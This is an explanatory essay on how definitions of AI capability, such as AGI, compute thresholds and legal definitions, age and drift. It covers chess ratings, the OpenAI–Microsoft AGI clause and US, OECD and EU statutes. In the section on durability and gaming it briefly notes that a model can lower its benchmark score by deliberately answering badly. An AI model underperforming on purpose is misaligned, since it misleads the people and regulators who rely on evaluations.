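# Defining AI capabilities by comparison with humans: how such definitions age, and how the alternatives compare

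## What it means to define AI by comparison with humans, and how a definition can age

Laws, contracts and company safety policies on artificial intelligence have to state which systems they apply to, and many do so by comparing systems with people. For example, a system may count if it outperforms humans at most work, reaches expert level, or completes a task that takes a person eight hours. Such definitions are human-referenced, meaning that they define a capability in terms of human performance, jobs, working time or human-like traits. The best-known example is probably in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

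Two other kinds of definition don't compare AI with humans. A compute-based definition sets a threshold in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. The European Union's AI Act by default puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26. A task-based definition asks whether a system can complete a named task, such as breaking into a simulated company network and taking control of it without help, regardless of how well a human would do. In practice, these approaches mix. A tester who adds that the same break-in would take a professional twenty hours is using human time as a unit of measurement.

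The wording of these definitions matters because they act as triggers, conditions that bring a duty or a right into force. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold has to assess and report risks that a smaller rival can ignore. A company may keep or lose access to its partner's technology depending on whether AGI exists yet. A laboratory that promised tighter security for models above a certain level of ability has to pay for it once a model reaches that level. Someone stands to gain or lose money depending on whether a system meets the definition, and the rule was often written years before anyone built that system.

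### A property, a proxy and a line

Any such rule has three parts. The first is a property C that its drafters fear or hope for, such as the ability to do serious damage or to replace paid work. Nobody can measure C directly, so the second part is a measurable proxy M, such as a test score, a number of FLOP, or the result of a match. The third is a threshold T, and the rule applies when M reaches T. The rule may work well when it is drafted, because the systems that reach T are the ones with a lot of C. Later it may stop working well because of drift, which is a change in which systems a definition picks out, or in what we can infer from it about them, while its words stay the same.

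A definition that compares AI with humans can change in meaning as the humans change. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" never was a well-defined comparator, since people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools. Of these, access to tools matters most for how a definition ages. Suppose a contract refers to an AI system outperforming humans at legal research, and a few years later most lawyers do their research with an AI assistant. If "humans" means lawyers working unaided, somebody now has to assemble a group of them for the test. If it means lawyers as they actually work, the standard rises with every new model. And if those lawyers may use the very system being tested, they can copy its answers, so it will hardly ever outperform them.

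The link between M and C can also change. Training compute is the standard example. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold comes to correspond to more capable models than it was meant to. Exam scores have a related weakness. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70% and leading models had reached 85–88%. It also cites models that beat people on academic tests but did worse than people on more realistic work. A person with a high score usually has years of training and a good deal of practical competence, but a machine can get the same score without either, so an M that worked for sorting people need not work for sorting machines.

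A scale can also stop distinguishing between systems because every system of interest is above T. On a test, this is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models. For each test, they took the five best models and asked whether the gap between first and fifth place was larger than the statistical noise expected from a test of that size. They found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60. The exact count depends on how many models are compared. When they used the top three models instead of five, only about half of the tests stayed in the same saturation class, although the ranking of the tests hardly changed.

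They chose at the outset not to define saturation as reaching human level, because models that all outperform people may still differ measurably from one another. A human-level threshold can therefore stop distinguishing between models well before the test itself does.

### The example of chess

Chess has already gone through this process. Let C be strength at chess, M the result of a match against the world champion, and T more than half the points. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue met the condition in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Some observers thought the match conditions had favoured the machine, and three matches between programs and leading players in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, so a strict reader could have considered the question open until 2006, when a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik. Stockfish is a free chess program, and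 its developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. "Beats the best human" is now true of Stockfish, its rivals and programs on a phone, so a buyer or a researcher cannot use it to judge which of them is better.

Chess players had another measure all along. The rating system that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised around 1960 compares players with each other. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the score that A should expect is

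E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player with a rating of 2400 against one with 2200. The difference is 200, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect 76 points. After each game the rating moves by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the step. With K at 10, the usual value for top players, the favourite gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

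The formula doesn't refer to a champion or a ceiling, so it could still measure progress after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Stockfish 14 was rated at least 400 points above Stockfish 7, which had been among the top programs of 2016. By the formula, a 400-point lead corresponds to a score of 91%. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, which corresponds to a score of about 56% against Stockfish 18.

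An Elo rating can only be compared with other ratings from the same pool of players. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 on a list for another variant. Neither rating should be compared with 2882, the highest official rating any human has reached. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that learned by playing, put the best engines of its day above 3200, but warned that computers and officially rated humans had played too few games against each other to connect the two pools accurately.

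Even within one pool, the level of skill that a rating represents can change. If every player improves by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same and no rating moves. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports what looks like a case of this in 3.9 million tournament games between humans. In the autumn of 2020, a much stronger generation of free chess engines came out, and players could study with them. Ratings hardly changed (the median went from 1951 to 1928), but the share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%, and draws are more common between stronger players.

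Judging by the draws, a player rated 2000 after the change resembled one rated 2144 before it, and a 1700 resembled a 1906. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had only the results of games, not the moves or any record of who used an engine, so the cause can only be inferred from timing. If the 144-point difference reflects a real gain in strength, a rule written in 2019 around "the level of a 2000-rated human" would have become considerably harder to meet. An unchanged program that had just met the rule then would now score about 30% on average against 2000-rated players.

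Correspondence chess went further, because its players may use engines during the game. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games at the top level end in a draw. Elo ratings stagnated and became less able to distinguish the leading players. The human reference had changed because players had adopted engines, and the scale had also reached its limit because their play was nearly faultless. In 2023 the governing federation adopted a replacement rating system, designed by Glickman, in which the probability of a draw rises with the players' strength.

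The ratings used in ordinary tournament chess have also needed correction. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) records that actual results had stopped matching the formula's predictions, and that the international federation compressed the whole rating scale in March 2024 to bring them back into line. Elo has lasted partly because of its mathematics and partly because it has been maintained. No one maintains a threshold in a contract unless the parties appoint someone to do it.

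### The AI effect

Chess is also the usual example of how the meaning of "intelligence" shifts. People had long treated good chess as a sign of intelligence, but after Deep Blue won, critics put the victory down to brute-force calculation. This habit of no longer calling something intelligence, or AI, once machines do it is known as the "AI effect". AI100's *Defining AI*, written by a Stanford study panel in 2016, refers to the historian Pamela McCorduck and also calls the effect the "odd paradox", in which people get used to a new technology and stop counting it as AI.

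The best-known statement of the idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who in his *CV* gives his wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates it to about 1970. He is usually misquoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which concerns the name of a research field. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find a word other than "intelligence" for anything that a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

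Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, about 800 people read either an article on the AI revolution or one on the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, traits that people see as beyond machines. One article and one questionnaire cannot establish that people redefine what is human over decades, but the result is consistent with that. A rule about "human-like" AI, or about tasks that "require human intelligence", could therefore cover less as machines become more capable, because readers may be willing to call fewer abilities human-like. A rule that names a score and a group of people does not depend on the reader's feelings in this way.

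### Durability, gaming and coverage

We can compare definitions from all the families using three tests. One is durability, or whether a definition stays informative as systems improve. The match against the world champion did badly on this test, and Elo, with its repairs, did rather well.

A definition resists gaming if no one can meet it, or avoid meeting it, without changing the real capability. A firm that gains a right when AGI arrives wants its system to meet the definition, while a developer facing a new legal duty wants its system to fall just short. Training a model on a test's questions inflates its score, and a model can lower its score by deliberately answering badly. Keeping the questions secret makes copying harder but does not seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private tests about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private tests to examine.

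Coverage is whether a definition applies to abilities unlike human ones. Romero and colleagues propose grading the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly, with level L = −log_B(p) for some base B. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. This scale is far better than a comparison with "the average person", but it has an upper limit. In a world of about eight billion people, a question that only one person can answer is just below level 10. A question that no human can answer has p = 0 and therefore no level, even if machines can answer it.

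### The case for comparing with humans anyway

Romero and colleagues criticize how human baselines, the measured performances that AI systems have to beat, are produced. Many come from small groups of people who were easy to recruit, often graduate students or crowd workers. Yet they want to keep the comparison with humans because people know roughly what other people can and cannot do. Policy-makers and the public can therefore use it without training, an advantage that any alternative has to match. A minister who hears that a system does the work of a junior accountant gets some idea of what it can do, which a figure like 10^26 FLOP would not provide.

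Comparing AI with humans also ties the definition to the consequences that rules are meant to address. Whether AI can take over a job depends on how well it performs compared with the people who do that job now. Some dangers also depend on how AI compares with human experts. If a shortage of trained virologists helps keep certain weapons out of reach, then "as capable as a trained virologist" comes close to describing the harm itself. Courts already use this kind of standard when they judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done.

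Apart from comparison with humans, there is no familiar yardstick for general ability like the one chess had because its games have winners. The nearest equivalent for AI in general is to rank models against each other, but Romero and colleagues call that reference point "very volatile" because the models in the ranking change so fast. They add that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions, given a good measure of difficulty, which suggests that a human scale reflects a real property of the tasks.

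*Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the main reason for caution, which is that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold, because human competence has many parts and a system can be far ahead on one and behind on another. This is a strong objection to using the human level as a finishing line, but a weaker one to using humans as a source of units. Romero and colleagues point to horsepower, which James Watt introduced to compare engines with something his customers knew, and to the metre, which began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Both units lasted because people fixed their values and stopped remeasuring the horse or the globe. A human baseline can be fixed in the same way if the people who set it state who took part, when, and with what tools, and then don't change it. Horsepower had the advantage, however, that power adds up, so two hundred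 horses have two hundred times the power of one, while it is much less clear what two hundred times a chemist's ability would mean.

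## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, made the two companies' rights depend on whether AGI existed. At first the clause limited a licence that came with a $1 billion investment. By the end, about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue also depended on it. The companies rewrote the terms at least twice before dropping the clause in April 2026, and OpenAI never formally declared that it had built AGI.

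### From mission statement to contract

The definition began as part of a mission statement. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No investor's rights depended on either promise, so a loose definition did little harm. Even the founders varied the wording, and Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*.

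Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. The deal excluded AGI itself. This was consistent with OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

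The announcement described AGI differently, as a system that masters more fields of study than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A system could fit that description without doing any paid work, and one that did most routine jobs better than the people in them might not be a world expert in anything.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement used almost the same wording as the charter, but with "systems" changed to "a highly autonomous system". The change could matter if OpenAI had separate models for legal work, accounting and design, because together they might satisfy the charter while none of them satisfied the contract.

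### What the definition leaves open

"Humans" could mean the average adult, the average person in each job or the best person in it, with or without AI tools. "Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing the same work more cheaply. A system that makes slightly more mistakes than an accountant at a hundredth of the price might qualify only on the second reading. "Work" may or may not include manual work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing "cognitive tasks" as well as a human, which is a considerably weaker requirement. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also raises the question of whether anyone could measure all this before companies deploy the system, or while legal and ethical objections slow its use. By 2023, researchers at Google had proposed a graded framework instead.

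An invented example shows the effect of "most". An economy has 100 workers in five occupations, and a system outperforms the workers in three of them.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the system outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 35 | $30,000 | $1.05 million | No |
| Builders | 25 | $40,000 | $1.00 million | No |
| Bookkeepers | 20 | $40,000 | $0.80 million | Yes |
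| Programmers | 12 | $100,000 | $1.20 million | Yes |
| Lawyers | 8 | $150,000 | $1.20 million | Yes |

If we count occupations, the system outperforms humans in three out of five and is AGI. If we count workers, it outperforms only 40 out of 100 and is not AGI. If we count pay, it covers $3.2 million out of $5.25 million, or 61%, and is AGI. Pay is perhaps the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but then raising care workers' pay to $65,000 would reduce the system's share to 49%, and it would no longer be AGI. Counting tasks gives yet another answer, since a system might do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation and still be unable to do any of the jobs alone.

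The definition also doesn't specify the date at which work is counted. Suppose employers replace all the bookkeepers and programmers with the system, and work that no human does any more drops out of the count. The remaining pay is $3.25 million, of which the lawyers earn $1.2 million, so the system's share falls from 61% to 37%. If the 32 people who lost their jobs become care workers at $30,000 each, the share falls to 29%. The system is as good as before, but it no longer counts as AGI because employers adopted it. The parties could prevent this by fixing the list of occupations and their pay at some date, though the list would gradually become outdated.

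The definition also has poor coverage. Work that no human can do has no workers or wages, so it adds nothing to any of these counts, however valuable it is.

### The profit test

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A definition that left so much open was a serious risk with $10 billion at stake, and the 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

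Reports differ on how this condition related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition, so a system would have had to outperform humans at most work and also be able to earn the required profits. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) treats it as an alternative, so either a declaration of AGI or reaching the profit threshold could have ended Microsoft's access to later models. The first reading gives Microsoft more protection, and the word "only" in The Information's account supports that reading.

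On that reading, the test solved a real problem by preventing OpenAI from cutting off its investors before it had technology that could earn them the returns it had promised. OpenAI was also losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the parties could treat AGI as years away, regardless of what the models could do.

But an ability to generate profits has to be forecast rather than read from the accounts, and the forecast depends on prices, competitors and costs. OpenAI could raise the forecast by cutting research, and Microsoft, as its exclusive cloud provider, could lower it by charging more, without any change in what the models can do. Profit is also a poor proxy for general ability. A narrow product that sells well could earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system would earn nothing if its developer gave it away.

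The sum used in the profit test may also have changed. GeekWire, reporting from the Musk trial, describes a January 2023 memo that projected a return of $92 billion for Microsoft, with a footnote that raised the figure by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it doubles in about four years. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so a profit test no longer had a maximum to refer to. Neither company has disclosed whether they replaced it with another figure.

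### Who gained from a declaration

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Ticong reports that after such a decision Microsoft would have kept the existing models but risked losing everything developed afterwards, and that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. This gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI and Microsoft an incentive to deny it. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. It had reason to worry because, as its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified, the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

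The revenue share also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI. According to Reuters, OpenAI owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, an obligation that would essentially have ended with AGI. OpenAI would then have kept about $2 billion more of every $10 billion in sales.

These incentives make it hard to interpret either side's statements about AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He said a few days later that he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one (*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, 2026). Nadella replied, in *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, that AGI was still quite far off and that it was not for him or Altman to declare. Both men may have been sincere, but each man's position also suited his company. Neither thought highly of the term. The Decoder notes that Altman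 had called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a few months before the companies signed a new agreement that relied on it.

### The expert panel and the compute limits

That agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This fixed the most obvious fault, that one party judged its own case. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and it had no public definition to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies named neither the members nor the criteria. The panel also lacked the earlier decisions that help courts apply vague standards, so it would have had to choose for itself between counting workers and counting pay.

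The agreement also reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would still end its exclusive rights and the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The announcement gave no figure and didn't make clear whether the thresholds were a maximum or a minimum. Ticong read them as a maximum, while *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that the models must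 exceed them. A maximum makes more commercial sense, because it would restrain a competitor with access to OpenAI's methods, whereas a minimum would forbid only the smaller models. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* also describes the terms as limitations.

If the compute threshold was a ceiling, it was a compute-based definition in a contract that otherwise relied on a comparison with humans. Unlike thresholds in public law, which mostly bring duties to test and report, it would have restricted what a company could build. The parties could check it by counting operations, without a panel, but like any fixed compute threshold, it would have allowed more capable models as algorithms improved. It would also have given Microsoft one reason to welcome a declaration of AGI, because the limit applied only until that declaration.

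### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they did not disclose the definition. Altman told CNBC (2026) the same day that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, "given that we think it's like a near term thing now".

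Amazon's investment may nevertheless have had an AGI clause. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report that $35 billion of it would depend on either an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The published filings confirm the listing condition but redact the other milestone. GeekWire took Altman's remark as a sign that the redacted milestone wasn't AGI, but the remark doesn't settle the matter, because a deal can pay out at AGI and continue afterwards.

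Two months later, on 26 April, Altman (2026) restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity in *Our principles*, this time without defining AGI. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue if the rate is 20%. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, concluded, as Willison had, that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the compute limits.

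### Did the definition kill the clause?

One explanation is that the definition was too vague to base a contract on. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on part of an insurer's risk from hurricanes and other disasters. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. These bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a given place. Similarly, buyers of biotech companies tie later payments to whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

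The rival explanation is that both companies wanted commercial certainty and freedom to work with others. OpenAI listed "flexibility, certainty" among the aims of the amendment, much of which concerned cloud services and exclusivity, not the definition of AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes two analysts with commercial explanations. One thought the change would ease regulators' worries about customers being tied to Microsoft, and the other saw Microsoft reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By June, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) described Microsoft as trying to prove that it could achieve superintelligence on its own.

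Even with a perfect definition of AGI in the contract, investors considering OpenAI's shares wouldn't have known whether a fifth of its revenue would go to Microsoft for one more year or for ten. Microsoft would still have faced losing rights just as the technology became most valuable, whereas a biotech buyer pays more when it gets something worth more. Altman's reason for avoiding such clauses in new deals also concerned timing, since AGI seemed near, although he did mention that people define it in different ways.

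The commercial explanation therefore accounts better for the timing and breadth of the amendment. The definition's vagueness probably added to the pressure, because a company can price an uncertain date more easily than the judgement of an unnamed panel. But the definition never failed in practice, because OpenAI never submitted a declaration to the panel. The dates and the cap that replaced it are much harder to dispute or to game. However, they no longer serve the purpose of the 2019 deal, which was to keep AGI out of an investor's licence, because Microsoft has its rights through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds before then.

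## The legal definition of AI in the United States: from "human-like" to "super intelligence"

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a definition they could use to tell when something had happened. Most laws on AI define it for a simpler purpose, to establish what the law covers. When a law funds research on artificial intelligence, for example, nobody gains or loses a right on the day a particular system meets the definition. US federal law contains two definitions of this kind. Congress passed one in 2018, and much of it compares machines with humans. The other, from the start of 2021, makes no such comparison, and since September 2026 it has also been the US government's definition of "Super Intelligence".

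Three programs make good test cases for these definitions. The first is a spreadsheet solver. A shop manager enters hourly wages and the number of staff needed each hour, and the solver finds the cheapest rota using a mathematical method from 1947. The second is a chess program such as Stockfish, which searches through millions of positions and evaluates them with a small neural network. The third is an agent, a language model with access to software tools, whose owner has told it to raise an online shop's revenue. The agent sets its own subgoals, such as rewriting the product pages, bargaining with suppliers and opening an advertising account.

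### Five descriptions in the 2019 defence act

Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 told the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI. Subsection (g) defines AI with a list of five descriptions:

1. a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data;
2. a system that solves tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action";
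3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", including cognitive architectures and neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

A system has to fit only one of these to count as AI. Because the subsection uses "includes" and not "means", a system that fits none of them could also count.

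The wording about tasks "requiring" human-like cognition has a logical problem. If a program solves a task by a method unlike human thinking, the task evidently didn't require human-like cognition. Before 1997 a lawyer could have argued that beating the world chess champion required human-like planning, but Deep Blue's victory that year made the argument much weaker. On a strict reading, a task stops counting once a machine masters it by a non-human method, which builds the AI effect into the statute. On a looser reading, a task counts if people need cognition to do it. This avoids the problem, but people also need cognition to do arithmetic, so this reading covers the spreadsheet solver and probably a pocket calculator.

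Whether a system is "designed to think or act like a human" depends on what its designers intended. That phrase alone covers Maia, a chess program that researchers trained to predict ordinary players' moves, including their mistakes, but not Stockfish, which is far stronger and isn't meant to play like anyone. Stockfish qualifies only because the drafters added neural networks by name, although a network that scores chess positions isn't an attempt to imitate a human in any useful sense.

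The contrast between human-like and rational systems follows a scheme in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They treat a rational system, roughly, as one that picks the action that best achieves its objective. A solver that finds the cheapest rota arguably does that. The agent fits several items on the list, since it works without much oversight, plans and communicates. The description of unsupervised systems could cover even a thermostat, which works unattended in unpredictable weather. That description and the one of rational systems are so wide that the comparisons with humans hardly affect which systems the law covers.

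When the White House budget office applied this list to federal agencies in 2024, it added that systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules don't count as AI, which probably excludes the solver. It also said that no system should be excluded just for being simple.

### "Human-defined objectives"

Congress defined AI differently in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), covers any machine-based system that can work towards "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding something that affects a real or virtual environment. The wording comes almost unchanged from a recommendation adopted in May 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

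In this definition, humans set the objectives and supply some of the inputs. The definition doesn't depend on how well a person would do the same task, so it is not human-referenced, although it assumes a relationship between people and machines that may not last.

The spreadsheet solver seems to qualify, because the manager sets the objective and the rota is a recommendation that affects a real shop. But in the statute's second sentence, AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner" and use the models to formulate options. Here the manager built the model of the shop by hand, and the solver only found a solution. An OECD expert group had allowed for models that people build manually, but Congress left that option out. It isn't clear whether the second sentence restricts the definition or merely describes how such systems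 usually work. The law firm Wiley (2026) gives only the first sentence when it explains the definition in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, and the solver is AI under that sentence alone.

The chess program is an easy case, because its objective is to win and its moves are decisions in a virtual environment. The agent is a harder case, because its owner defined the objective of raising revenue but nobody defined the objective of opening an advertising account. The statute covers the agent if a human only has to define the overall goal, but may not if a human has to define every objective the agent pursues.

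The word "can" narrows this gap considerably, because a system qualifies if it *can* work towards human-defined objectives, whatever else it does, and nearly any useful system can. Only a system that pursued its own goals and accepted none from people would clearly fall outside the definition. No such system is on sale, but legislators would presumably want a safety law to cover it. The phrase "human-defined" also leaves room for a developer to argue in court, though weakly, that the law doesn't apply to a harmful step its agent took if that step served no human-defined objective.

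The definition has another gap in its list of outputs, which covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. A language model's text may count as a series of predictions, because the model predicts the next word, but a picture or a song fits the list less obviously. In 2019 few people drafting definitions were thinking of programs that produce pictures and songs on request.

### The OECD revision and the EU's version

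The OECD closed both gaps in November 2023. Its revised definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead of human-defined ones, and adds "content" to the list of outputs. The OECD explained that an objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, but that it can also be implicit in a set of rules or arise because the system can learn new objectives, so the agent's subgoals are no longer a problem for the definition.

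The revision also made inference central to the definition. An AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This was meant to separate AI from ordinary software, which follows instructions written by a programmer, but "infers" is vague in borderline cases. One could describe a solver as inferring the best rota from the wages and staffing needs, or as merely calculating it.

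Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses nearly the same words. It adds that an AI system is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes after release can still qualify. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had kept "human-defined objectives" and attached a list of techniques that included search and optimisation, so the solver would have counted as AI. The recital that explains the final definition excludes systems based only on rules that people have written.

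In February 2025, the Commission tried to clarify what the definition covers in guidelines that are not binding on courts. The guidelines exclude standard spreadsheet software, established optimisation methods, and a chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions with hand-made rules, because such a program has not learned from data. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, largely fits that description, so it would probably not be an AI system in Europe, while Stockfish probably would because it uses a trained network.

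| Definition | Spreadsheet solver | Chess program | Agent that sets subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) | Arguably, as a "rational" system | Yes, if it uses a neural network, and probably otherwise | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Yes on the first sentence, doubtful on the second | Yes | Yes, if a human set the overall goal |
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a human set the overall goal |
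| OECD, 2023 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | No, on the Commission's reading | Only if it learned from data | Yes |

The definitions mostly agree, except on the solver and older chess programs. They also put Stockfish and the agent in the same category, although one plays a board game and the other can spend money and sign contracts. The definitions have lasted partly because they don't make such distinctions. The US statute came into force almost two years before the release of ChatGPT and still covers most of what has appeared since. The definitions don't depend on how capable a system is, so a system doesn't enter or leave the category by getting better. For example, Stockfish 7 and the far stronger Stockfish 19 are both AI under the US statute.

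A broad definition of AI does little harm as long as a second condition determines who has which duties. In the EU's AI Act, duties depend mainly on how a system is used, with stricter rules for software that helps choose job applicants or grant loans, and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But when duties also depend on whether a system counts as AI, companies have a reason to keep their systems outside the definition. A bank could probably escape the Act's duties by replacing a trained credit-scoring model with rules its staff wrote by hand, and a rejected applicant might be no better off. The US definition has had less of this problem, mostly because fewer duties have depended on it.

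### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, and so do statutes, which a president cannot amend by order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name at the United Nations a week before signing the order, then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

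The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) already covers. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey (2026) therefore describes the immediate change as linguistic. The word changed while the systems it refers to stayed the same, which is the reverse of drift. One odd result is that a spreadsheet solver that draws up a rota counts as Super Intelligence under the first sentence of section 9401(3).

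According to Stanciuc, the White House justified the change in its fact sheet by objecting that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

The objection is partly right. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The objection also applies fairly well to the 2019 defence act, which refers to systems that think or act like a human. It doesn't apply to section 9401(3), the definition that the order keeps, because that definition never mentioned human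 thinking. "Super" is itself a comparison, and most readers will take it to mean superior to people. The order therefore puts a comparison with humans into the name of a category whose definition has none.

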